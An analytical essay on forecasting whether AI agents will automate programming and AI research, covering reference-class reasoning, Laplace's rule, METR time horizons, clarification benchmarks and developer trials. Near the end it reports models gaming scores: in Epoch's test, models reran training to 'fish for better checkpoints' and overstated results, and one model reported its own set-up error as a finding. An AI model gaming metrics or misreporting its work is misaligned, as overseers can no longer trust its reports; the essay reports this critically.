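### Why the method works for essays and railways

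People who plan a task usually picture each step going as intended. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who first planned where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they correctly remembered finishing those one day before the deadline too. Past completion times reflect unforeseen problems, such as lost notes or a bad weekend, that a plan leaves out.

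Experts make the same mistake. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls leading a team that wrote an Israeli school textbook on judgment in the 1970s. After a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and thought progress was good. The book then ran into the usual delays for textbooks. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later wrote that, when both views are applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". The economist Robin Hanson passed this on to a futurists' mailing list, and in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change for the same reason.

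Planners now use the method for large public works. According to *The outside view*, a chapter of an online textbook, planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. They can correct such estimates with Bent Flyvbjerg's database of major projects, which decision-makers have used for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail.

Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, accepts all this and compares it to drawing balls from a barrel. Earlier draws are a good guide if the next ball comes from the same barrel, meaning that the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Tram lines roughly meet this condition. The waves of automatic programming shared a purpose, but compilers, theorem provers and diagram tools work in very different ways, and language models work differently again.

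Every technology has a success rate of zero until somebody builds it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Outside View's Domain*, gives the example of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew after every earlier flying machine had failed. So we can't tell from a rate of zero whether the next attempt will succeed. The number of failures is still evidence, because a long run of them is more likely if the problem is hard.

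### A worked illustration

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose there have been six waves of automatic programming: compilers and COBOL, programs derived from logic, fourth-generation languages, the Fifth Generation project, CASE tools, and model-driven and low-code tools. None replaced most programming. What is the chance that the seventh, language models, will?

The simplest answer comes from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far and wants the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains the rule. It treats each case as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance is equally likely. If *s* of *n* trials have succeeded, the chance that the next one will is

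(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

| How to count the six waves | Successes | Trials | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate failures | 0 | 6 | 1/8 |
| Compilers succeeded, the rest failed | 1 | 6 | 2/8 |
| All failed for one shared reason | 0 | about 1 | 1/3 |

Counting compilers as a success doubles the chance to 2/8. But compilers left programmers with plenty to do, so this is the chance of another partial success rather than of machines doing the whole job.

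The third premise of the sceptical argument is that all six tools failed for the same reason, which was that they could not work out what a vague request left unsaid. If so, anyone who understood the first failure could have predicted the other five, and those five add little evidence. A sceptic who accepts this premise therefore can't also count the failures as six independent ones.

A sceptic who thinks that whatever stopped earlier attempts at automatic programming will also stop language models may not need to count past failures. Suppose language models would certainly fail if the old obstacle remains, and would otherwise have an even chance of success. If there is an 80% chance that the obstacle remains, their overall chance of success is 10%. If that chance is only 20%, their overall chance of success is 40%.

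We then update the probability using evidence about the new technology. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds that the forecast is right by how many times more likely the evidence is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. A chance of 1/8 means odds of 1 to 7. Suppose some result had a 60% chance of appearing if language models were going to replace most programming, and a 6% chance if they weren't. Seeing that result would multiply the odds by ten, making them 10 to 7, or a probability of about 59%.

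| Starting chance | Evidence 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier | 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 30% | 59% | 81% |
| 2/8 | 50% | 77% | 91% |
| 1/3 | 60% | 83% | 94% |

Switching from the harshest count of past failures to the mildest multiplies the forecast's odds by 3.5, less than the factor of 10 between the weakest evidence and the strongest. It is therefore worth arguing about how to count the waves when the evidence is weak. But if the evidence is 30 times more likely when the forecast is true than when it is false, even someone who counts six separate failures should think the forecast will probably come true.

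### The assumption inside Laplace's rule

With no trials, the rule gives a probability of 1/2. By that rule, a person in 1954 should have given the first compilers an even chance of replacing most programming, which is far too high.

Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, found the same fault when he applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. If every year since 1956 counts as a failed trial, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that the field's founders had a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Counting trials in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed.

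Davidson's remedy was to choose a more sensible chance for the first trial, 1/*N*. In the simplest version of his method, the chance after *n* failures is

1 / (*N* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Suppose instead that a well-informed person in 1954 would have given compilers a 1-in-20 chance. After six failures the chance falls to 1/26, or just under 4%, a drop of less than a quarter. The same three strengths of evidence then raise it to about 11%, 29% and 55%. So anyone who ends up with a very low probability does so mainly because they started with a low one, rather than because of the failures.

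Davidson reached the same conclusion about AGI. A person who gave it much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. He chose a first-trial chance of about 1 in 300 a year, which gives 4% by 2036. Defining a trial by the amount of research or computing power instead of by the calendar multiplied the estimate by two to four, because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. If we also measure trials in automatic programming by effort, CASE tools were a small trial compared with what companies now spend on language models, and their failure is correspondingly weaker evidence.

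A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Davidson's report, called the framework useless, arguing that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had conceded that a constant chance of success is unrealistic, but argued that his results depended mostly on the numbers he put in and hardly on the model of repeated trials. When he assumed instead that researchers must complete several steps in sequence, the yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's after a few decades.

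The more important limitation is that Davidson deliberately excluded evidence of how close researchers are to the goal. He published the framework in March 2021, before GitHub Copilot appeared, and meant its output as a starting point to be corrected with other evidence.

### Choosing the class

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether a forecaster can find a suitable class for an unprecedented event. In 2005 Hanson proposed collecting past predictions of events that the forecasters called unprecedented and counting how often those events happened. Yudkowsky (2005) replied that Hanson already knew roughly what such a class would show when he thought of it. He asked why Hanson should not instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought forecasters could take an outside view only when they could look up the last dozen times someone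 tried pretty much the same thing.

Hanson's own outside view of AI led to a bold forecast. *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson 2008) listed four occasions when growth suddenly accelerated: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From the gaps between them, Hanson inferred that another such change would be substantially overdue within a century, and that the economy might then double every week to every month. Another writer classed the prediction of an AI-driven transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that such beliefs had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky said he could answer with the origin of life and the origin of human design, but he called this game "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes.

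Hanson objected that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He saw outside and inside views as lying on a continuum, where an outside view relies on features widely known to be good or bad predictors and an inside view relies on longer chains of inference about hidden workings. He thought people should compare the track records of the concepts they use. That is a fair test, and it also applies to "automatic programming", though the term's meaning has changed so often that its track record is hard to judge.

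A forecaster can place today's coding predictions in at least three reference classes. The first is failed programming tools, which gives the 1/8 in the illustration. The second is ambitious research projects, which suggest better odds. Davidson listed 11 goals that scientific and technical fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years, about as long as people have been working on automatic programming. The third is tasks that machine learning eventually automated after decades of disappointment with hand-written rules, such as transcribing speech, translating, reading handwriting and playing Go. Counting these four as four successes in four trials, Laplace's rule gives 5/6.

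Going from 1/8 to 5/6 multiplies the odds by 35, more than any other change in the illustration. But the members of the first class were picked because they failed, and those of the third because they succeeded. Davidson's list of achievements was also picked for success, and he lowered his estimate to allow for that. The list does show that researchers can fail to reach a goal for 70 years and then reach it, though not how often that happens. A fair count would require listing tasks before anyone knew which ones machines would master.

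*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that the term "outside view" has become misleading. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, noticed that people used it for reference classes, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and feared that the others were benefiting from its scientific reputation. He recommended dropping the term and naming the actual method. A reviewer replied that people misuse many good words and that this is not a strong reason to give them up. The reviewer suggested instead that people say more exactly what they mean, which Kokotajlo called very sensible. Another reader liked the essay but still found the term useful for separating arguments about patterns from arguments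 about mechanisms.

By his definitions, the argument from six waves is an analogy, since the sample is small and the cases differ. An analogy can still be evidence, but it doesn't justify as much confidence as the psychologists' hundreds of essays did. Sceptics who appeal to the outside view also have to account for the trend in what coding agents can do. Extending that trend is also an outside view, in the loose sense, and it supports the opposite conclusion.

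An argument about causes can sometimes override a pattern. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) warns against extending a pattern after its underlying cause has changed. His example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Engineers thinking at human speed produced that growth, so he would not expect the same rate from minds a million times faster. A commenter pointed out that people who had bet on their own theories against the Moore's law graph had mostly done badly. Yudkowsky would override a pattern only if the causal argument went deeper than the pattern and the support for it was strongly one-sided.

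"Programmers remain necessary after every new tool" is a pattern of this kind, and it becomes much weaker evidence if language models can on their own fill in the details a request leaves out.

### When a promise tells us little

Past promises to automate programming are weaker evidence than past attempts. Suppose a vendor would announce the end of programming with 95% probability if its tool could bring that about, and with 90% probability if it couldn't. The announcement is then only about 1.06 times as likely if it is true as if it is false, so it should raise the probability that it is true from, say, 12.5% to about 13%. If vendors behave like this, forecasters should give their announcements almost no weight.

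Ignoring a promise leaves the probability where it was before the promise was made. A smoke alarm that goes off every morning, whatever is in the toaster, is no reason to think the house is safer from fire than other houses. Only failed attempts can lower the estimate, because they are evidence of how hard the problem is. The objection that "they have always promised this" is a good reason not to believe the forecasters, but it is hardly any evidence about the technology.

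For the same reason, a prediction that coding agents will replace most programming deserves more weight from someone who was unimpressed by fourth-generation languages and CASE tools than from someone who was excited by both. Only the first person has shown that their enthusiasm depends on what they see.

Believers in the current AI wave face a similar difficulty, because people also said "this time is different" in earlier waves. In 2008 Robin Hanson predicted that people would make excuses for treating AI as an exception, and recalled claims that the old rules supposedly didn't apply to the dotcom economy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that in each AI boom people had mainly pointed to demonstrations of new things machines could do. He asked what evidence there was that the current boom was different, and thought human-level AI was probably at least a century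 away. Although his question still needs an answer, his estimate is no guide to coding agents, because the best demonstration he had to consider was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players.

An impressive demonstration isn't enough to answer the record of failure, because the earlier waves that failed had impressive demonstrations too. A good answer would identify something observable now that was missing from every earlier wave, preferably something named in advance, so that nobody could have picked it to suit the conclusion. Rich and Waters named such a standard in 1992, when they wrote that a machine would need conversation, broad knowledge and sensible assumptions before it could work from a brief request. The forecast has to rest mainly on direct tests of how far agents meet that standard on real work.

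People who cite such tests should count them as carefully as they want sceptics to count failures. Three independent results, each three times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, multiply the odds by 27 and raise a probability of 1/8 to 79%. If all three come from similar benchmarks that share a flaw, such as tidy instructions that leave the agent nothing to ask about, they are worth little more than one result and raise the probability to only about 30%.

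Neither side's argument establishes when full automation will happen. Laplace's rule gives a probability that the next wave will succeed, but no date. Even after six separate failures, it implies a 46% chance that at least one of the next six waves will succeed, so a sceptic can't conclude from the record that success will never come. Even if the obstacle has gone, that doesn't establish how soon agents will do the whole job. Yudkowsky thought his kind of causal reasoning could support a claim that progress should speed up, but not a claim about how much. Someone who predicts full automation by 2030 also needs evidence about how fast the agents are improving.

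## Evidence on whether coding agents can work from informal instructions

Most tests of coding agents are easier than the brief requests Rich and Waters had in mind, because a test is simplest to grade when the instructions specify exactly what counts as success. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on how much the instructions left for the agent to work out.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

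METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simplified form, the chance on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

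1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the agent succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

The curve averages over tasks that suit the model and tasks that don't. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

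*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, tested 12 models on 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, up from a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

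The trend is more certain than the individual figures. METR (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 in January, but only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and by May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these are estimates. The figures also depend more on the method of analysis as models fail fewer tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

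ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress and would hardly affect a forecast for 2030.

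A steady doubling of time horizons may also not represent steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, but not the growth since then, because newer models have horizons well past 30 minutes.

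The larger problem is that the tasks leave out the context that informal instructions rely on. METR designed the tasks in its original set to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, so that they would be fair to people and agents who had never seen the project. If the octal-number function were one of them, the instructions would have to specify what to do when the number is too large. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and says most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the existing code.

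Parnas expected a machine given only a description of the result to find a hopelessly inefficient method. Coding agents find workable methods for jobs that take a professional days, which is strong evidence against his objection. But for those jobs, someone had already decided what the program must do, which sceptics consider the hard part.

METR's November update included a few tasks without a checkable answer, and agents did worse on them. One task was to design a test of AI that METR could use in its own research. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the results good enough to use, though they rated the attempt by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar.

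### Real work at Epoch AI and OpenAI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models on its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six models tested in November, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

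In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report an October round that tested slightly older models. They marked the models' work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. The tasks ranged from coding and data analysis to graphic design and planning research, and the models had to gather some of the context themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

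The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. When Fable 5.1 had to design a chart, it crammed in too much information, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart without being told to leave most of the information out. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. The mistake didn't come from a gap in the instructions, since a careful researcher who saw so many empty answers would have suspected the set-up.

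The test makes the models look worse than they are for two reasons. First, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the average excludes the clearest success. Second, people's first drafts often need revision too, although a colleague can usually fix a draft after a short conversation, whereas Hong et al. say somebody has to find and correct each of the model's mistakes.

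*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures OpenAI has published on the work its own staff give to agents. The agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). By the simplified curve above, however, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on about 93% of three-hour tasks. According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

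Naam (2026), an author and investor, tries to measure the gap between models' time horizons on real work and on METR's scale in his commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, he estimates that the horizon on real work is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. His estimates for the same models on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

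These ratios are rough. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so he is comparing one estimate with another. Some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, an objection he discusses. Employees also choose what to delegate, and they will hand agents harder work as the agents improve, which keeps the success rate down. These problems together probably don't explain all of a thirtyfold gap. Real assignments seem to be much harder for agents than test tasks of the same length. Missing context is a plausible reason, but these figures can't separate it from other reasons, such as the size of the existing code.

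### Tasks with details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (2025), first released as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, tested the effect of missing information on coding agents. A language model shortened real bug reports from open-source projects, removing details. Agents then tried to fix each bug from the full report, from the short report, or from the short report with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full one.

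Asking questions improved the models' success by up to 74% over working from the short report alone. But the models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, and they seldom asked questions unless the instructions encouraged it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent fixes 60% of bugs from full reports, 30% from short ones, and 50% from short ones when it can ask questions. Without the missing details, its success rate drops by 30 percentage points, and asking questions recovers 20 of those points, or two-thirds. The agent could avoid the drop entirely by making perfect assumptions about the missing details, or reverse it by asking perfect questions. Rich and Waters wanted a machine that would make some assumptions and ask some questions.

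The models in *Ambig-SWE* are now old, so the size of the effect has probably changed. But the agents in *BASIS* still seldom recognised and closed such gaps in 2026.

An agent shouldn't always ask about a gap it notices. A good programmer could settle four of the five questions about the octal function without asking the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, and used the results to train models to ask more useful questions. The experiment covered only one round of questions, so it doesn't show how a conversation might develop.

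Later benchmarks use longer or more varied tasks. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks, including office work in a simulated company, and gave agents a tool for questioning the user. The instructions warned agents that critical information might be missing and told them to use the tool to get it. Clients rarely give such a warning. Good results therefore show that an agent can work out what to ask, but not that it would think to ask without the warning.

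*AM-Bench* (2026) compares each fully specified task with six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. For a shop that wants software to handle refunds, the versions might look like this:

| Kind of information | Full | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build a page where staff approve refunds | Make refunds work better | A description of the refund process, with no request |
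| Context | Orders are in the 2026 database | Orders are in the database (there are two) | Nothing about where orders are |
| Constraint | Never refund more than the customer paid | Keep refunds reasonable | No limit mentioned |

The last cell is the most dangerous in practice because software with no limit on refunds runs normally until somebody abuses it. An agent that receives no goal, by contrast, will probably have to ask for one, and an agent that can't find the orders will get an error.

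*AM-Bench* also separates average success from consistency. An agent that succeeds once in three tries on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and never on the others. The second agent is much more useful because users can learn which tasks to give it.

The benchmark closest to Rich and Waters's accounting example is *SWE-Clar*. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, and clients paid at least $4,000 for each. The agent receives an incomplete request and some files, and can question the client before building the software. It then answers questions that test whether it understood what the client wanted, and separate tests check the finished program. An agent that answers the questions correctly but fails the program tests understood the job but built the software badly. If it passes the program tests despite getting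 the questions wrong, it was probably lucky, or the tests missed something.

Even here, the client's answers are fixed before the agent starts, because otherwise nobody could grade the result. Thomas objected that real clients often don't know what they want until they have seen something they don't want. None of these experiments tests how well an agent helps such a client. Researchers are still working on the simpler problem of when an agent should ask questions. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (November 2026), for example, proposes a way to clarify requirements when the agent needs them.

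### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Informal requirements also include conventions that programmers on a project take for granted, such as how to name functions, where to put new code and how much documentation to write. Automated tests check few of these. METR says that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

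In a small 2025 study, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the code that METR's reviewers examined was ready to add to the project. It often lacked tests of its own or adequate documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules.

A larger METR study in March 2026 asked open-source maintainers to review solutions that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted, so some of their rejections reflect personal taste or inconsistency. METR already adjusted its estimate of one half to account for this.

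Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers. Many objections of this kind are easy to fix once raised, and a project can write down its conventions in a file for agents to read. The result therefore mostly concerns first attempts by unbriefed agents, and it comes from older models. It still explains how an agent can score highly on tests while leaving its users plenty to do, so a company that counts only passed tests will overestimate how much of its programmers' work the agent has taken over.

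### Developers with and without AI

The most direct test of whether agents help people who already know a project is to randomize when they may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

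The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading, correcting and discarding code. METR thought one likely cause was that the models lacked context the developers had about their projects. The trial is therefore some evidence that unstated context mattered a great deal with the tools of early 2025. The developers' mistaken belief is also a reason for caution about surveys in which programmers estimate how much time AI saves them.

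The 19% slowdown from METR's first trial is out of date, though people still quote it. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). Newly recruited developers were about 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero.

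METR considered even these results unreliable because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had not submitted some tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR was also paying less than before.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and that AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. A trial of all ten would find a saving of 25%. If the developer leaves the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, it will find no saving. The second trial therefore probably understated the benefit, though nobody can tell by how much. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long a single task took. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

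The second trial is also a year old, and the agents of late 2026 can complete much longer tasks. It is reasonable to expect a larger saving from them, but the trials don't measure it. The trials also measure how much AI helps an expert who can fill in missing context and reject bad code, not whether an agent could do the job for someone who can't.

### Anthropic's figures on code written by Claude

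Companies' own figures are more recent. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives Claude's share of code contributions as over 90% in September. It also shows that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, as Montoro reported. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

The two figures are hard to combine. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of 45 times as much code, people wrote the other 10%, which is 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to write several times as much as they did before Claude wrote most of the code. For their own output to stay level, Claude's share would have to be about 98%, which is compatible with "over 90%". The company may also be counting contributions for one figure and lines for the other.

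Anthropic's engineers give agents most of the coding. The company would have little reason to keep so much of the agents' code if it didn't work, so this is good evidence that agents are useful to people who know exactly how to work with them, though it is weak evidence of how much more useful software the company makes.

More code can mean more features, but it can also mean more tests, scripts that somebody runs once and deletes, or the same function written three times because an agent did not find the first version. A good engineer sometimes improves a program by replacing 500 lines with 50. If agents make code easier to write, people will ask for code they would once have done without, such as a small tool to inspect one experiment. Such code may be worth having, but each line is worth less than the lines engineers wrote when writing code took more effort.

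Review time also limits how much of the extra code people can check. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than 11 hours to read one day's code. So either agents do much of the checking, or people leave much of the code unread. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that on GitHub, a large increase in lines of code came with a much smaller increase in finished releases. That is a reason not to treat 45 times the code as 45 times the output, although Anthropic's engineers may get more out of agents than the average developer.

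The share of code written by an AI also doesn't show who made the decisions. If Claude writes all the code for a feature, its share is 100% whether the engineer spent a morning working out how the feature should behave or typed one vague sentence.

### Which of Rich and Waters's conditions agents now meet

The table applies Rich and Waters's conditions to current agents.

| What a brief request requires | Verdict | Reason |
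|---|---|---|
| Conversation in ordinary language | Met | Agents take instructions in English and can discuss them |
| Broad knowledge of the user's field | Met for published knowledge, partly for private knowledge | Real work depends on context that nobody has written down for the agent |
| Sensible assumptions about what the request leaves out | Partly met | Agents fill common gaps well, but often follow a mistaken request literally or ignore a project's conventions |
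| Asking when the request gives no clue | Partly met | Agents make good use of answers but often fail to see that they need to ask |
| Helping users who don't yet know what they want | Untested | Each benchmark fixes the right answer in advance |

The sceptic's fourth premise, that language models leave people to work out what the software must do, is therefore too strong. Agents now do part of that work, which no compiler or CASE tool did, but they don't yet do it reliably enough for someone who can't check the result. The scores on real work fit this description better than the time horizons do.

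The untested condition is the hardest to study, because the only standard for success is the client's opinion of the finished software. A fair test might give an agent and a human developer the same vague request from the same kind of shop owner, let each build, show and revise the software for several months, and then check which shops still use it.

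## Whether the comparison extends to AI doing research

None of the earlier automatic-programming efforts aimed to automate research, so their failures are not direct evidence about the forecast that AI will soon do AI research. They are relevant only if the obstacle that kept COBOL and CASE tools from automating programming would also keep AI from doing research. Sceptics can argue that it would, because researchers usually start with even less of a specification than programmers do.

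### Research as a missing specification

A shop owner who can't describe the software they want can still recognise a wrong total, but in research there may be nobody who can recognise the right answer. Suppose a team notices that training a chatbot on rude jokes also makes its medical advice worse, and wants to know why. The team has to decide whether the question is worth a month's work, which explanations to test, what result would settle it and when to give up. Nobody could fully specify this work beforehand, because the specification would have to include the answer the team is looking for.

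Hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an agent can't use it to choose hypotheses, or to learn that an approach has failed and it should start again.

Training may add to the difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This method works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

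### Research against a measurable score

Much AI research has a measurable goal. If the goal is to train a model faster, an agent can change the code, time the training run and keep the change if it helps, without anyone specifying what the faster code should look like.

Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and has it make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52x by April 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Models have also become good at reproducing published results from the original code and data. Anthropic reports that their success rate on CORE-Bench, which tests this skill, was about 20% in 2024 and that they had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

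Some of this work starts from loose instructions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a "fairly underspecified prompt". Post-training follows a model's initial training on a large body of text and shapes how it behaves. OpenAI said Sol's work saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that Luna's 81-page technical description doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

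Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI (2026) that AI systems already code well enough to automate a major component of AI research and speed up everyone who does it. That can be true even if other components are hard to automate. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each separately for automation, which is more informative than a single rating for the whole field.

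AI agents can improve a score without finding new ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models compete on a task of this kind without internet access. The models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resembled published ones.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could find a new idea when it had a score to guide it. Researchers had recently published a post-training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch picked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Each had to invent a technique that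 beat a strong existing baseline, without internet access. Epoch then compared the improvement with SDPO's.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded changes that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's technique would have scored 51.5. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

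Both models claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a better score, and the transcripts show that both had identified that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. For example, if a useless technique scores 50 on average and typically varies by a point from run to run, the best of twenty runs will score about 52. Rich and Waters's warning that someone can always cheat while following a contract's exact wording also applies to scores.

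The models had a number to beat, so an unclear goal does not explain this result well. Lack of an idea was not the only problem either, because newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even though Epoch gave it the text of the paper. These models had a known method and a clear measure of success, but could not get the method to work as well as its inventors had.

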